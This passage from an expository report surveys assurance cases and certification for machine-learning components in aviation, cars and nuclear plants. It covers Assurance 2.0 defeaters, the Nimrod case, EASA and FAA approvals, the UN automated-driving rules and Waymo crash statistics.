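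Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps:

1. Describe the environment.
2. State what the system must do in it.
3. Analyse the hazards.
4. Write safety requirements.
5. Check that those requirements deal with all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the specification and the finished system satisfy the requirements.
8. Build the assurance case.

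They consider steps 3, 5 and 8 the most important, most difficult and most likely to fail. Nearly all the evidence about a trained network belongs to step 7. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly criticize research on "guaranteed safe" AI, which aims to prove that a system meets a formal safety specification, for covering only steps 1, 4 and 7. They also warn that assurance can fail if it addresses the wrong risks or if its claims are not explained to the people affected.

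### Recording the doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter kind of assurance case. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), explains that existing assurance cases had worked well for traditional systems but poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

In Assurance 2.0, the smaller claims should logically guarantee the larger one. Where they don't, the author has to add the missing condition as a further claim, such as claim 4 for the car. The method also separates what a test measured from the useful conclusion drawn from it. SMIRK's testers measured a miss rate of 3.2 per cent on simulated pictures. To conclude that the system finds people on country roads, they would also have to argue that the simulator is realistic.

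Evidence counts only as far as it changes what an assessor should believe. Suppose an assessor thinks a detector is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one would pass a simulator test 95 per cent of the time, but a bad one trained on the same simulator would pass 90 per cent of the time. After a pass, the probability that the detector is good is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51 per cent

so the test has added almost nothing. If a bad detector passed a road test only 10 per cent of the time, a pass on the road would raise the probability to 90 per cent.

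The method's main tool against overconfidence is the defeater, a recorded doubt about any part of the case. Authors must either refute each defeater with a separate argument or openly accept it as a residual risk. They keep refuted defeaters because a later reviewer may have the same doubt. Three invented entries for the car illustrate the possible outcomes.

| Doubt | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
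| The test data may include nobody in a wheelchair | Testers run 3,000 encounters with wheelchair users and find no dangerous misses | Refuted for miss rates above one in 1,000 |
| At ten pictures a second, waiting for five takes too long | Developers reduce the wait to two pictures and repeat the false-alarm tests | Refuted after a change of design |
| A child may run out 10 metres ahead at 60 km/h | No detector can help, since the car needs over 17 metres to stop | Accepted as a residual risk, with an estimate of how often it will happen |

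Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument finished only when nobody can think of new information that would change its conclusion. A pedestrian detector can hardly meet this standard, because someone can always imagine another kind of person that it has not seen. Many of the doubts about such a component will therefore remain as residual risks, and the decision will depend on how well someone can estimate them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that Assurance 2.0 does not set confidence thresholds, so practitioners have to propose them for each system. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), the developers of Assurance 2.0 do not think that a single number can express confidence, and they look separately at the support for a case, the arguments against it and the doubts that remain.

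A list of defeaters can give false comfort if its authors record only the ones they can answer. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers document defeaters inconsistently, which makes it possible to game an audit. They propose a standard card with 16 criteria, including who raised the doubt, why it was dismissed and what risk remains. They have tried the cards on two systems but have not yet studied whether they help reviewers.

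### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod over the preceding years, and it should have identified this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for about 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, and did not tell its customer, the Ministry of Defence. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and make them shorter and easier to understand.

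The most serious criticism of assurance cases concerns the form itself. An author who must argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and a long document can hide the gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this danger and name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance. They recommend independent challenge, in which reviewers look for defeaters and someone writes a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe.

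Independent challenge also failed on the Nimrod, where the project's adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, endorsed the safety case without reading BAE Systems' reports. An independent adviser needs time to read the case, enough knowledge to question it and the authority to delay approval. Yu and colleagues describe a related problem, in which reviewers who have to find the argument in hundreds of pages may check the presentation and neglect the reasoning. The discrepancy between SMIRK's two limits is easy to see in a table of four requirements, but would be much harder to find in 500 pages.

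### Do assurance cases improve decisions?

To test directly whether assurance cases work, researchers would have to ask similar assessors to judge the same systems with and without one, then find out which judgements were right. For rare accidents, that could take decades. In 2017, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reported to NASA on this question, using more than 50 published sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. They set out evidence for and against seven claimed benefits. Such a review can collect experience and opinion, but it cannot measure how many bad decisions assurance cases prevented.

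Some measured evidence exists on the narrower question of whether reviewers agree with one another. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two experts' scores for 171 defeaters, or doubts, that a language model had written about the safety cases of a car's adaptive cruise control and of the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. The experts scored how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the explanations of why the cruise control case was flawed, they agreed on 42 of 75, slightly less often than chance would predict. If two experts cannot agree on whether a doubt is well founded, the decision about a system may depend on who reviews it.

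### Templates and automated reviewers

Templates could make cases more consistent. Lee and colleagues offer reusable structures for claims, arguments and evidence about AI systems, along with four patterns for common problems. One pattern applies when nobody knows the right answers, so developers argue instead that the AI system is no worse than whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues illustrate the approach with a government system for evaluating tenders. For a critical system, this comparison requires good evidence about the old arrangement, which, as they note, often never went through certification. A template can remind an author to list residual risks, but an author in a hurry can fill it in without thinking through the argument.

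Language models may soon write much of this material. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, investigated whether any science supported such proposals, and reported that the FAA's roadmap for AI safety suggests AI could generate certification documents automatically. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, noted that engineers may produce good cases either because they struggle with them or in spite of it. If the struggle is what helps, having a model write the case would remove much of the benefit, since the engineers would no longer have to find the gaps in their own reasoning.

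Yu and colleagues tested language models as reviewers. They gave four published assurance cases to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all much older than today's best models, and collected 960 reviews. The study could not measure accuracy because there was no agreed list of the flaws in these cases, so one researcher rated each review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an average of 1.95 when its instructions included a step-by-step method and an example. Its average for usefulness alone was worse, at about 2.7. The models' verdicts on the cases mostly agreed no better than chance. Gemini once reported that two claims with the same label both lacked evidence, when only one did.

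Rohlinger and colleagues trained a small program to predict the experts' scores for defeaters. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and both wrong and missed labels lower the score. But a program that reproduces the scores of experts who disagree may only reproduce their opinions. Rohlinger and colleagues also cite Graydon's finding that such studies often treat any hazard or failure as a defeater, although a defeater is supposed to expose a flaw in the argument. A general search for defeaters may therefore be no substitute for a hazard analysis.

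Planting known flaws in finished cases would be a better test, because researchers could count how many a model finds and how many false ones it reports. Two of the cases that Yu and colleagues used happened to contain duplicated labels, and the models regularly found at least half of these, but a duplicated label is far easier to spot than a hazard that nobody has written down.

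## What has aviation accepted so far?

Aviation regulators judge such arguments one project at a time, and they have accepted very few learned components. Brazil's regulator has approved a cockpit warning that uses neural networks, and the FAA and Collins Aerospace have agreed on how to show that the company's cruise-altitude network complies with the rules. Both systems only advise the pilot and do calculations that engineers could already do in other ways. A camera system that looks for other aircraft is much more similar to the pedestrian detector, and it had passed only half of its audits by late 2025.

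### Europe: guidance first

EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and has since moved from general guidance towards specific approvals. In its paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA sorts applications into four levels by the role left to people.

| AI level | What the AI does | What the person does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information that feeds no decision | Has no direct contact with it | Tidying stored flight data |
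| 1 | Helps someone perceive, analyse or decide | Decides and acts | Warning that the runway is too short |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically | Oversees it | Braking after such a warning while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Runs an operation with little or no human involvement | May be absent | Flying a cargo drone with no pilot |

These levels are different from assurance levels, which depend on how bad a failure would be. A runway warning is at AI level 1 no matter how dangerous a missed warning would be. If engineers connected it to the brakes, it would move to AI level 2. Its assurance level might rise too, because a false alarm could then brake the aircraft without the pilot's agreement.

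The explanation needed from a component depends on the person's role. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants engineers and certifiers to be able to investigate the model's behaviour, and pilots to get enough information to judge its outputs in time. Where developers cannot fully explain a model, the agency expects additional safety measures. It also wants the system to record data for monitoring and accident investigations. EASA warned the Asian and Pacific regulators that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", which is consistent with the experiments on automation bias.

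Another objective calls for a numerical limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs, which developers could calculate from a separate test set.

For now, EASA will accept learned components only at assurance level C or below. They must also be trained by supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and training must finish before installation. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the limit to a lack of operating experience and of accepted assurance techniques, and expect the agency to revisit it as the techniques improve.

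Most of the framework is still provisional.

| Document | Content | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 2 (March 2024) | Guidance for AI levels 1 and 2 | Published, not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at AI levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to respond to them in September |
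| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Adds AI level 3, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error | Comments closed on 12 August 2026, with a consolidation phase to follow |
| Second rule proposal | Would apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation | Still to come in September 2026 |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) gives the September status. An NPA is a "notice of proposed amendment", so even the most formal of these documents is a draft. The NPA also responds to the EU's AI Act, which requires aviation rules to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

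EASA can handle some applications before the final rules are ready, either by writing a special condition (an extra requirement for one design) or by settling a question with the applicant in a certification review item. Europe's first approvals therefore also depend on case-by-case agreements, although the concept papers give applicants a rough idea of what to expect.

### The United States: cases first

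The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, starts from the existing rules, which require a system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, whatever technology it uses. The FAA expects these rules to be adequate for a trained network, but it accepts that the more detailed software guidance is inadequate because engineers cannot trace a network's weights to requirements.

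An applicant and the FAA fill that gap with an issue paper, a document that records a new certification question and how they have agreed to settle it. Once several issue papers have dealt with similar uses, the FAA plans to turn them into a position paper on that kind of use, and eventually into an advisory circular for the whole industry. The roadmap scheduled two draft policies for the end of 2024 and the first position papers for early 2026, but gave no date for an advisory circular. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed nothing, so the agency was not consulting on any such policy.

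This route lets the FAA learn from real designs before it writes general rules, but it gives the next applicant little certainty. Congress is interested in the procedure for other reasons. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill, mainly about electric air taxis, that would make the FAA publish a plan for improving the issue-paper process. Congress was still considering the bill in August.

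The roadmap separates "learned" AI from "learning" AI. Developers train a learned component before it enters service and then keep it fixed, so the FAA can assess the exact version that will fly. A learning component keeps changing in flight. Nobody can assess every version, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA gave learning AI a low priority and expected it to remain a research topic for more than three years. For learned components in highly critical functions, it thought internationally agreed methods might be possible in three to five years, between 2027 and 2029.

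The FAA wants to gain experience first where failures do least harm, including on experimental aircraft and small drones. The roadmap says that level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system that could cause loss of control. On an airliner, loss of control would normally be catastrophic and require level A. The same network could be acceptable on a drone years before anyone can certify it for an airliner, and a good record on drones would be little evidence of a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

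The FAA, NASA and industry are also exploring an alternative to the long lists of software objectives. Developers would argue that their system has three "overarching properties". Intent means that the defined behaviour is what people actually want, correctness means that the system behaves as defined, and innocuity means that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. The roadmap calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI, and the network that recognised bears by the snow behind them is an example of the problem.

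The two agencies also describe the human role differently. EASA has used the term "human-AI teaming" for AI level 2, whereas the FAA tells developers to treat AI as an algorithm and never as a member of the crew. The FAA fears that treating software as a colleague would make it unclear who is responsible, and would lead pilots to expect human-like mistakes from it when it fails in other ways.

### The Collins cruise-altitude adviser

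An airliner's most economical altitude changes during a flight. The aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, which usually makes a higher altitude more efficient, but a strong headwind there can cancel the benefit. A conventional program can calculate the best altitude, but this takes a lot of computation. Collins trained a small neural network to do this instead. The function, called Recommended Cruise Level, displays a suggestion that the pilot can accept or ignore.

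Collins could have offered this function without a network. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, told a conference panel that the aim was to test the certification route and that the capability was not new, Autonomy Global reported. The work with the FAA took more than a year.

The company deliberately chose a function at level D. A poor suggestion might waste fuel or give the crew a little extra work, but it cannot change the aircraft's altitude by itself. If the same network sent its answer straight to the autopilot, engineers would have to repeat the hazard analysis, and the level could rise even if the weights stayed the same.

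Collins began by sending the FAA a white paper with three kinds of information:

- the design of the network, its intended use and its operating domain
- the training data, how engineers had collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including the tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA then agreed to a method of compliance, which states what evidence Collins can use to show that it meets each requirement. The FAA recorded this in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q, which applies to several of its minimum standards for aircraft equipment. The agreement does not by itself show that any airline flies with the network.

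For the altitude adviser, the FAA's six characteristics of a deployed model might lead to questions like these.

| Characteristic | Question about the altitude adviser |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its suggestions match those of the slower program? |
| Behaviour | What does it suggest on ordinary flights, and what if someone enters an impossible weight? |
| Expected error | How far from the best altitude will it typically be in service? |
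| Level of confidence | How strong is the statistical evidence that its output is good? |
| Sensitivity | Could a small change in weight or wind move the suggestion by thousands of feet? |
| Data completeness | Do the examples cover every permitted combination of weight, temperature and wind? |

Every question has a practical answer because the inputs are a few measured quantities, and engineers could use the slower program to generate a million new test cases overnight. The pedestrian detector has no such program to serve as a reference, so the Collins case is good evidence that a network can pass through the existing process but weak evidence that a perception network could.

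### No discount for being a small part

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA did not relax its requirements for Collins, although the network was only one part of a larger software system. EASA follows the same policy, so a learned component must meet the full requirements of its assigned level even if the rest of the system is conventional.

This matters because conventional designs can often use a lower assurance level for some parts. ARP4754A, the usual guidance on developing aircraft systems, allows this when a catastrophic failure would require two independent parts to fail together. Developers can then build one part to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. They can put less effort into one part because the other can still prevent the accident.

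Suppose a manufacturer wanted a network to steer an airliner on the runway, with a simple monitor that stops the aircraft if it drifts. If a failure of the whole function would be catastrophic, conventional practice could allow the network to be at level C as long as the monitor is at level A. Without that reduction, the network stays at level A, where EASA will not yet accept it. Together, the two policies seem to rule out the approach that Bloomfield and Rushby favour, in which the safety argument rests mostly on a conventional guard.

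Regulators are cautious here because a reduction is justified only if the second part would catch the first part's failures, and engineers have little operating experience of how networks fail in aircraft. Even the taxiing monitors described earlier were not fully independent of one another. In its roadmap, the FAA also asks why a backup that can guarantee safe operation shouldn't be used all the time. The usual answer is that the backup is safe but can do less. For example, it can stop the aircraft on the runway before it drifts into the grass, but it can't get the aircraft to the gate.

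Still, a blanket refusal is stricter than the mathematics requires. Littlewood and Rushby showed that a simple monitor that probably has no faults can reduce the risk from a complex component by a factor that assessors can justify. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that a component gets no reduction "simply because" it belongs to a larger system, which may leave room for an applicant with strong evidence about a particular monitor. At level D a reduction is hardly an option, because the only lower level, E, imposes no software objectives. Collins therefore gave up very little by accepting the policy, but it would be a much greater loss for the maker of a more critical system.

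### Daedalean's traffic detector

PilotEye, from the Swiss company Daedalean and the American avionics maker Avidyne, is a harder test. A camera on the aircraft films the view ahead, neural networks look for gliders, birds, parachutes and other hazards that may not broadcast their position, and the system alerts the pilot. *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, reports that the networks can recognise an object only a few pixels wide but perform worse as visibility falls. The networks do not change in flight, and the company tests every update before mechanics install it.

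Daedalean had earlier carried out a research project with the FAA on a related system that uses a camera to guide landings. According to Daedalean, the FAA published a 140-page report on the project in 2022. The researchers flew the system and examined whether the W-shaped learning assurance process could meet the aims of a future FAA policy.

The FAA and EASA have assessed PilotEye at the same time, so that each can follow the other's progress. PilotEye had passed two of the four certification audits when AOPA described it in late 2025, and the third had been due to start that summer. In August 2025 the drone maker Destinus announced that it would buy Daedalean and use the technology in its own unmanned aircraft.

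Forecasts of approval have been too optimistic. In the undated article *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois wrote that the first approvals might come within twelve months, starting with runway-overrun alerts, followed by traffic detection. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of that year. AOPA reported that the traffic detector's audit process was still unfinished.

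The delay is understandable. Like the pedestrian detector, PilotEye has no reference program, so its developers must show that their flights covered enough weather, landscapes and kinds of aircraft. Its advisory role limits the harm from a missed alert, since the pilot can still look out of the window. But pilots may look less carefully once they rely on the system, and the assessment has to allow for that.

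### Has any learned function been certified?

On 29 December 2025, Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC, announced a special condition for AI when it approved a runway-overrun alert for an Embraer aircraft. ANAC said the alert uses multi-layer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, in "frozen" versions that do not change in service. It placed the system at AI level 1 because the alert only warns the pilot and cannot operate the controls. The claim in Luettig and colleagues' 2024 paper that commercial aircraft carry no AI may therefore be out of date.

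A runway-overrun alert predicts where the aircraft will stop and compares that point with the end of the runway. The UK CAA's *CS 26 205 Runway overrun awareness and alerting systems* requires it to do this both during the approach and on the ground. In the simplest version of the calculation, an aircraft that touches down at speed *v* and slows at a steady rate *a* needs a distance of

*v*² / (2*a*)

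Suppose it touches down at 70 metres a second with 1,600 metres of runway left.

| Touchdown speed (m/s) | Slowing each second by (m/s) | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2.5 (dry runway) | 980 m | Stops with 620 m to spare |
| 70 | 1.5 (wet runway) | 1,633 m | Runs 33 m past the end |
| 70 | 1.6 (slightly less wet) | 1,531 m | Stops with 69 m to spare |
| 65 | 1.5 (wet runway) | 1,408 m | Stops with 192 m to spare |

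A real system also has to allow for wind, weight, flap setting and the time before the brakes take full effect. ANAC says that Embraer chose neural networks because they calculate quickly and accurately with little memory and processing power. The networks therefore seem, like the Collins adviser, to approximate a calculation that engineers understand. The table also suggests that an assessor should check the networks' inputs as well as the networks themselves. A small error in the assumed braking can make the system predict a safe stop when the aircraft would overrun, so even a perfect network could fail to warn the crew if it were given a wrong report of the runway's condition.

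The position in Europe is less certain. In July 2026 EASA approved a runway-overrun alert for Embraer's E2 airliners, but neither of the two articles cited here mentions machine learning. Donald (2026), in *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA*, refers only to "Embraer-developed algorithms". Le Journal de l'Aviation (2026), in *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié…*, describes the system's inputs and says that ANAC had certified it earlier in the year.

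ANAC's announcement does not name the aircraft model. The E2 is the most likely candidate, because ANAC's *Operational Suitability Data (OSD)* (2025), an evaluation of what crews need to know, lists an overrun alert for the E2 versions in September 2024. However, Embraer also offers one for the Phenom 100, a small business jet. EASA has probably approved the system with the neural networks, and Dubois's forecast that overrun alerts would come first supports this. But it would be wrong to cite the July approval as Europe's first certified learned component without a statement from EASA or Embraer linking the approval to that system.

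The answer also depends on what counts as learned. The FAA's roadmap says that ACAS X, the newest family of collision-avoidance standards, uses risk models developed through machine learning. But its advice comes from look-up tables that a program calculated in advance from a model of aircraft encounters. Engineers can examine each entry, which they can't usefully do with a neural network's weights.

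### The joint standard and the two highest levels

A common standard would spare manufacturers from negotiating every project with each regulator. ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to become that standard, but it missed its June 2026 target. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a committee meeting on 7 December. Supporting material and worked examples are due in June 2027.

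The delay matters most to EASA, which wants the standard in time for its own rulemaking. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA will recognise the standard only if it covers air traffic systems as well as aircraft and reflects a wide range of industry practice. The FAA mainly objects that the draft concentrates on the development process.

If published, the first issue would cover functions only up to level C, not the most critical ones at levels A and B. SAE International and EUROCAE present this limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The committee's members, who include the regulators, have not agreed on even initial guidance for the two higher levels.

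The published demonstrations also stop at level C. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a paper from August 2026, reports that researchers have fitted selected learned functions, such as recognising runway signs, into conventional assurance up to that level. It concludes that at higher levels the standard methods are insufficient and AI needs its own assurance framework.

Two statements in the committee's slides show why agreement is difficult. One treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect. The other equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. The two views are compatible at level D, where an occasional poor altitude suggestion does little harm. At level A, errors would have to be so rare that neither testing nor current proofs could show that a perception network met the requirement. Regulators could instead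 rely on a conventional guard to stop the remaining errors, but they would then have to give the network the relief they now refuse.

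## What do the rules for cars, nuclear plants and European products ask for?

Driverless cars that rely on neural networks for vision already carry passengers, while aviation regulators are debating the first components at level C. Private fleets of driverless taxis in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency figure in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, have seen hardly any proposals to use learned components for safety.

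### Four standards for one car

Suppose the automatic brake fails to stop for a pedestrian. The relevant standard depends on the cause.

| What went wrong | Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A loose connection blanked the camera | ISO 26262 | Hazards caused by malfunctions |
| Everything worked, but low sun hid the person | ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without any malfunction |
| The training data had nobody carrying a mattress | ISO/PAS 8800 | Extra work needed for AI in vehicles |
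| The car had no driver, and nobody had considered what a driver would have noticed | UL 4600 | The safety case for a vehicle that drives itself |

ISO 26262 grades hazards from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers score how severe the harm would be (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where it could happen (1 to 4) and how hard it would be for people to avoid it (1 to 3). Adding the scores gives the same levels as the standard's table: 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A.

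Missing a pedestrian at 60 km/h scores 3 for severity and, in city traffic, perhaps 4 for exposure. If the driver can easily brake instead, the score for controllability is 1 and the hazard is at level B. If nobody can react in time, that score is 3 and the hazard is at level D. SMIRK's developers assumed the driver could easily brake, while Rueß and Burton assume nobody can react in time, so this one judgement can move the same detector by two levels. At level D, the target for random hardware faults is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, but as in aviation, there is no such number for software.

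A detector that misses a person in low sun has not malfunctioned in the sense of ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448, engineers therefore have to look for the conditions that trigger such errors. When they know a situation is dangerous, they improve the system or restrict its use. They also have to search for unknown dangerous situations until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer has to propose and justify what counts as acceptable.

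ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, connects these two standards to model training. Developers turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements on the model and its data, collect evidence that both meet them, and write an assurance argument, much as in AMLAS. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO issues before it has enough agreement for a full standard.

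UL 4600 is an American standard that requires a safety case covering the whole vehicle and its upkeep. It contains long lists of things the safety case should consider, and developers must address each required item or justify leaving it out. An independent assessor then checks the case. The standard sets no pass mark for driving. The lists help with known hazards, but a developer can address every item and still overlook a new hazard.

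### Approval before the sale or correction after it

In Europe and Japan, an authority must approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet the federal safety standards. The regulator can test cars already on sale, investigate defects and force a recall. No federal standard sets how well an automated car must drive, although some states require permits. Companies must report certain crashes to the federal government, and much of the American evidence therefore comes from cars already on the road.

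The UN has now agreed on common rules for approval. On 24 June 2026 its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a regulation on automated driving systems, which Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, summarises. It covers systems that do all the driving within a stated operating domain. They must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk. A manufacturer has to supply:

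- a safety case
- a safety management system, which auditors examine
- evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads together
- monitoring and incident reports once the cars are in use

The regulation is not yet in force, but a UN official told reporters that he expected it to be in January 2027. The forum adopted identical rules under two treaties with different legal effects. Under a 1958 agreement, countries that apply the rules accept one another's approvals. According to a notification from the United Nations (2026), the rules will take effect for every party to that agreement that has not objected or asked to wait. The United States, China and Canada belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition and leaves each country to write the rules into its own law. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports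 that China's industry ministry is already drafting mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements.

A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the rules set no single performance figure to meet. This is an advantage for learned components, because developers could tune a detector to the dummies used in a fixed test. But two authorities could judge the same safety case differently, and under the 1958 agreement the more lenient verdict would count in every participating country.

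Even the comparison with a careful driver is open to interpretation. Suppose a car is passing parked vans at 60 km/h when someone steps out 30 metres ahead. A driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs 34 metres to stop, so an attentive human would also hit the person. An automated car that does the same passes if the standard is a model of a driver's reactions, but if the standard is careful behaviour, an assessor could ask why the car was passing the vans at that speed. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the UK proposed accepting both approaches, as long as manufacturers explain how they apply the standard.

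The new rules do not cover driver assistance, such as automatic braking in an ordinary car. A separate UN regulation requires automatic brakes to be tested on a track with dummy cars and dummy pedestrians. A good result shows that the whole chain from camera to brakes works for those dummies, but it gives little evidence of how the system would respond to a wheelchair or a mattress.

### What the driverless crash data can settle

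Waymo, the largest American operator, provides the best statistics. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarise the main comparisons with human drivers.

| Study | Miles without a driver | Comparison group | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Human crash rates from published research | 80% for crashes with a reported injury, 55% for crashes reported to the police |
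| Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024 | 25.3 million | Insured drivers from the same areas | 88% for property claims, 92% for injury claims |
| The same study | 25.3 million | Drivers of recent cars with driver assistance | 86% for property claims, 90% for injury claims |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Human drivers on similar roads in the same places | 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at junctions |

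The 95 per cent confidence interval for the last figure runs from 87 to 99 per cent. The insurance result rests on only two injury claims, where the average driver would have had about 26. Allowing for chance in so small a count, the reduction could be anywhere from 72 to 99 per cent, which is still too large to be due to chance alone.

Waymo's researchers produced the crash studies, and the reinsurer Swiss Re produced the insurance study with Waymo. The crash counts in the crash studies come largely from reports to the government, which outsiders can check, but Waymo supplies the mileage.

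Driverless cars can have a higher share of one kind of crash than human drivers and still have fewer crashes of that kind. Critics sometimes point out that driverless cars have an unusually high share of certain crashes, such as being hit from behind. Suppose human drivers have 40 crashes at junctions and 60 elsewhere, and driverless cars covering the same distance have 2 and 18. The share of crashes away from junctions is 90 per cent for driverless cars and 60 per cent for human drivers, although driverless cars have 70 per cent fewer of them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares such shares, so it can show what kinds of crash remain but not whether the cars are safer.

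In the places where Waymo drove, the data conclusively show a reduction in crashes that injure someone. The 2025 study also found a statistically significant reduction in serious injuries, but that finding is based on far fewer crashes.

Deaths are much rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles on American roads. By the rule for failure-free testing, a fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is lower. With one death, it would need about 395 million. Waymo reported 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. At that pace, it has probably passed 300 million since.

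Mileage is therefore no longer the only obstacle. People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In one of these, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Such a death counts in a crash rate even though better software could hardly have prevented it. The national average also includes fast rural roads where the taxis seldom drive, so they should probably be compared with a lower rate, and it would take more miles to show that they beat it.

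These results are better evidence than any test of a detector alone, because they measure injuries on real streets. They still do not show that the cars meet the UN standard, which requires them to match a competent and careful driver, because the human averages include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The insurance data also come from San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, where a detector rarely has to find a pedestrian in snow.

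### Nuclear plants: consequence and autonomy

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the United Kingdom (ONR) and the United States (NRC) published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper divides uses of AI into four regions, according to how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does by itself. It is not a set of requirements or official guidance.

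| | The AI informs or assists a person | The AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region 1: the most freedom to deploy | Region 2: operators must keep the model up to date, and have less time to step in |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Region 3: someone must verify each output before use, for example in designing a safety system | Region 4: the AI has to work, or sturdier systems must contain its failures, for example in reactor control and protection |

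People have time to check outputs in region 3. In region 4, they may be able to check them in principle, but not soon enough to prevent harm.

Placing a component in the right region requires considering its indirect effects on safety. The paper describes an AI system that looks for unnecessary maintenance on a plant's turbine. If it cuts too much maintenance, the turbine will trip more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor and place a demand on its safety systems. If a shutdown system fails once in 100,000 demands, tripling the number of demands triples the rate of failed shutdowns, even though the shutdown system itself hasn't changed.

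The regulators generally advise using the simplest technology that will do the job, which may mean using no AI. Operators who do want AI can put conventional limits on its outputs so that every output it can produce is safe. The regulators add that the consequences of failure may sometimes be so serious that AI would be very hard to justify. But a robot that handles material in a sealed glove box might be worth some risk of damage to the box, because it spares workers a dose of radiation.

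This caution rests on the strong claim that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. Assessors who take this literally must assume in Littlewood and Rushby's formula that the complex channel always fails, so the simple channel must meet the whole safety target alone. The statistics don't require such a strict assumption, because testers can measure an error rate for a narrow task if their examples represent the conditions of use. However, nobody can measure a rate as low as a reactor's protection system needs.

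### Welds and waste

Two UK projects show how nuclear operators want to use learned components. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes how regulators and four companies drafted mock assurance cases for components that inspect welds and sort radioactive waste.

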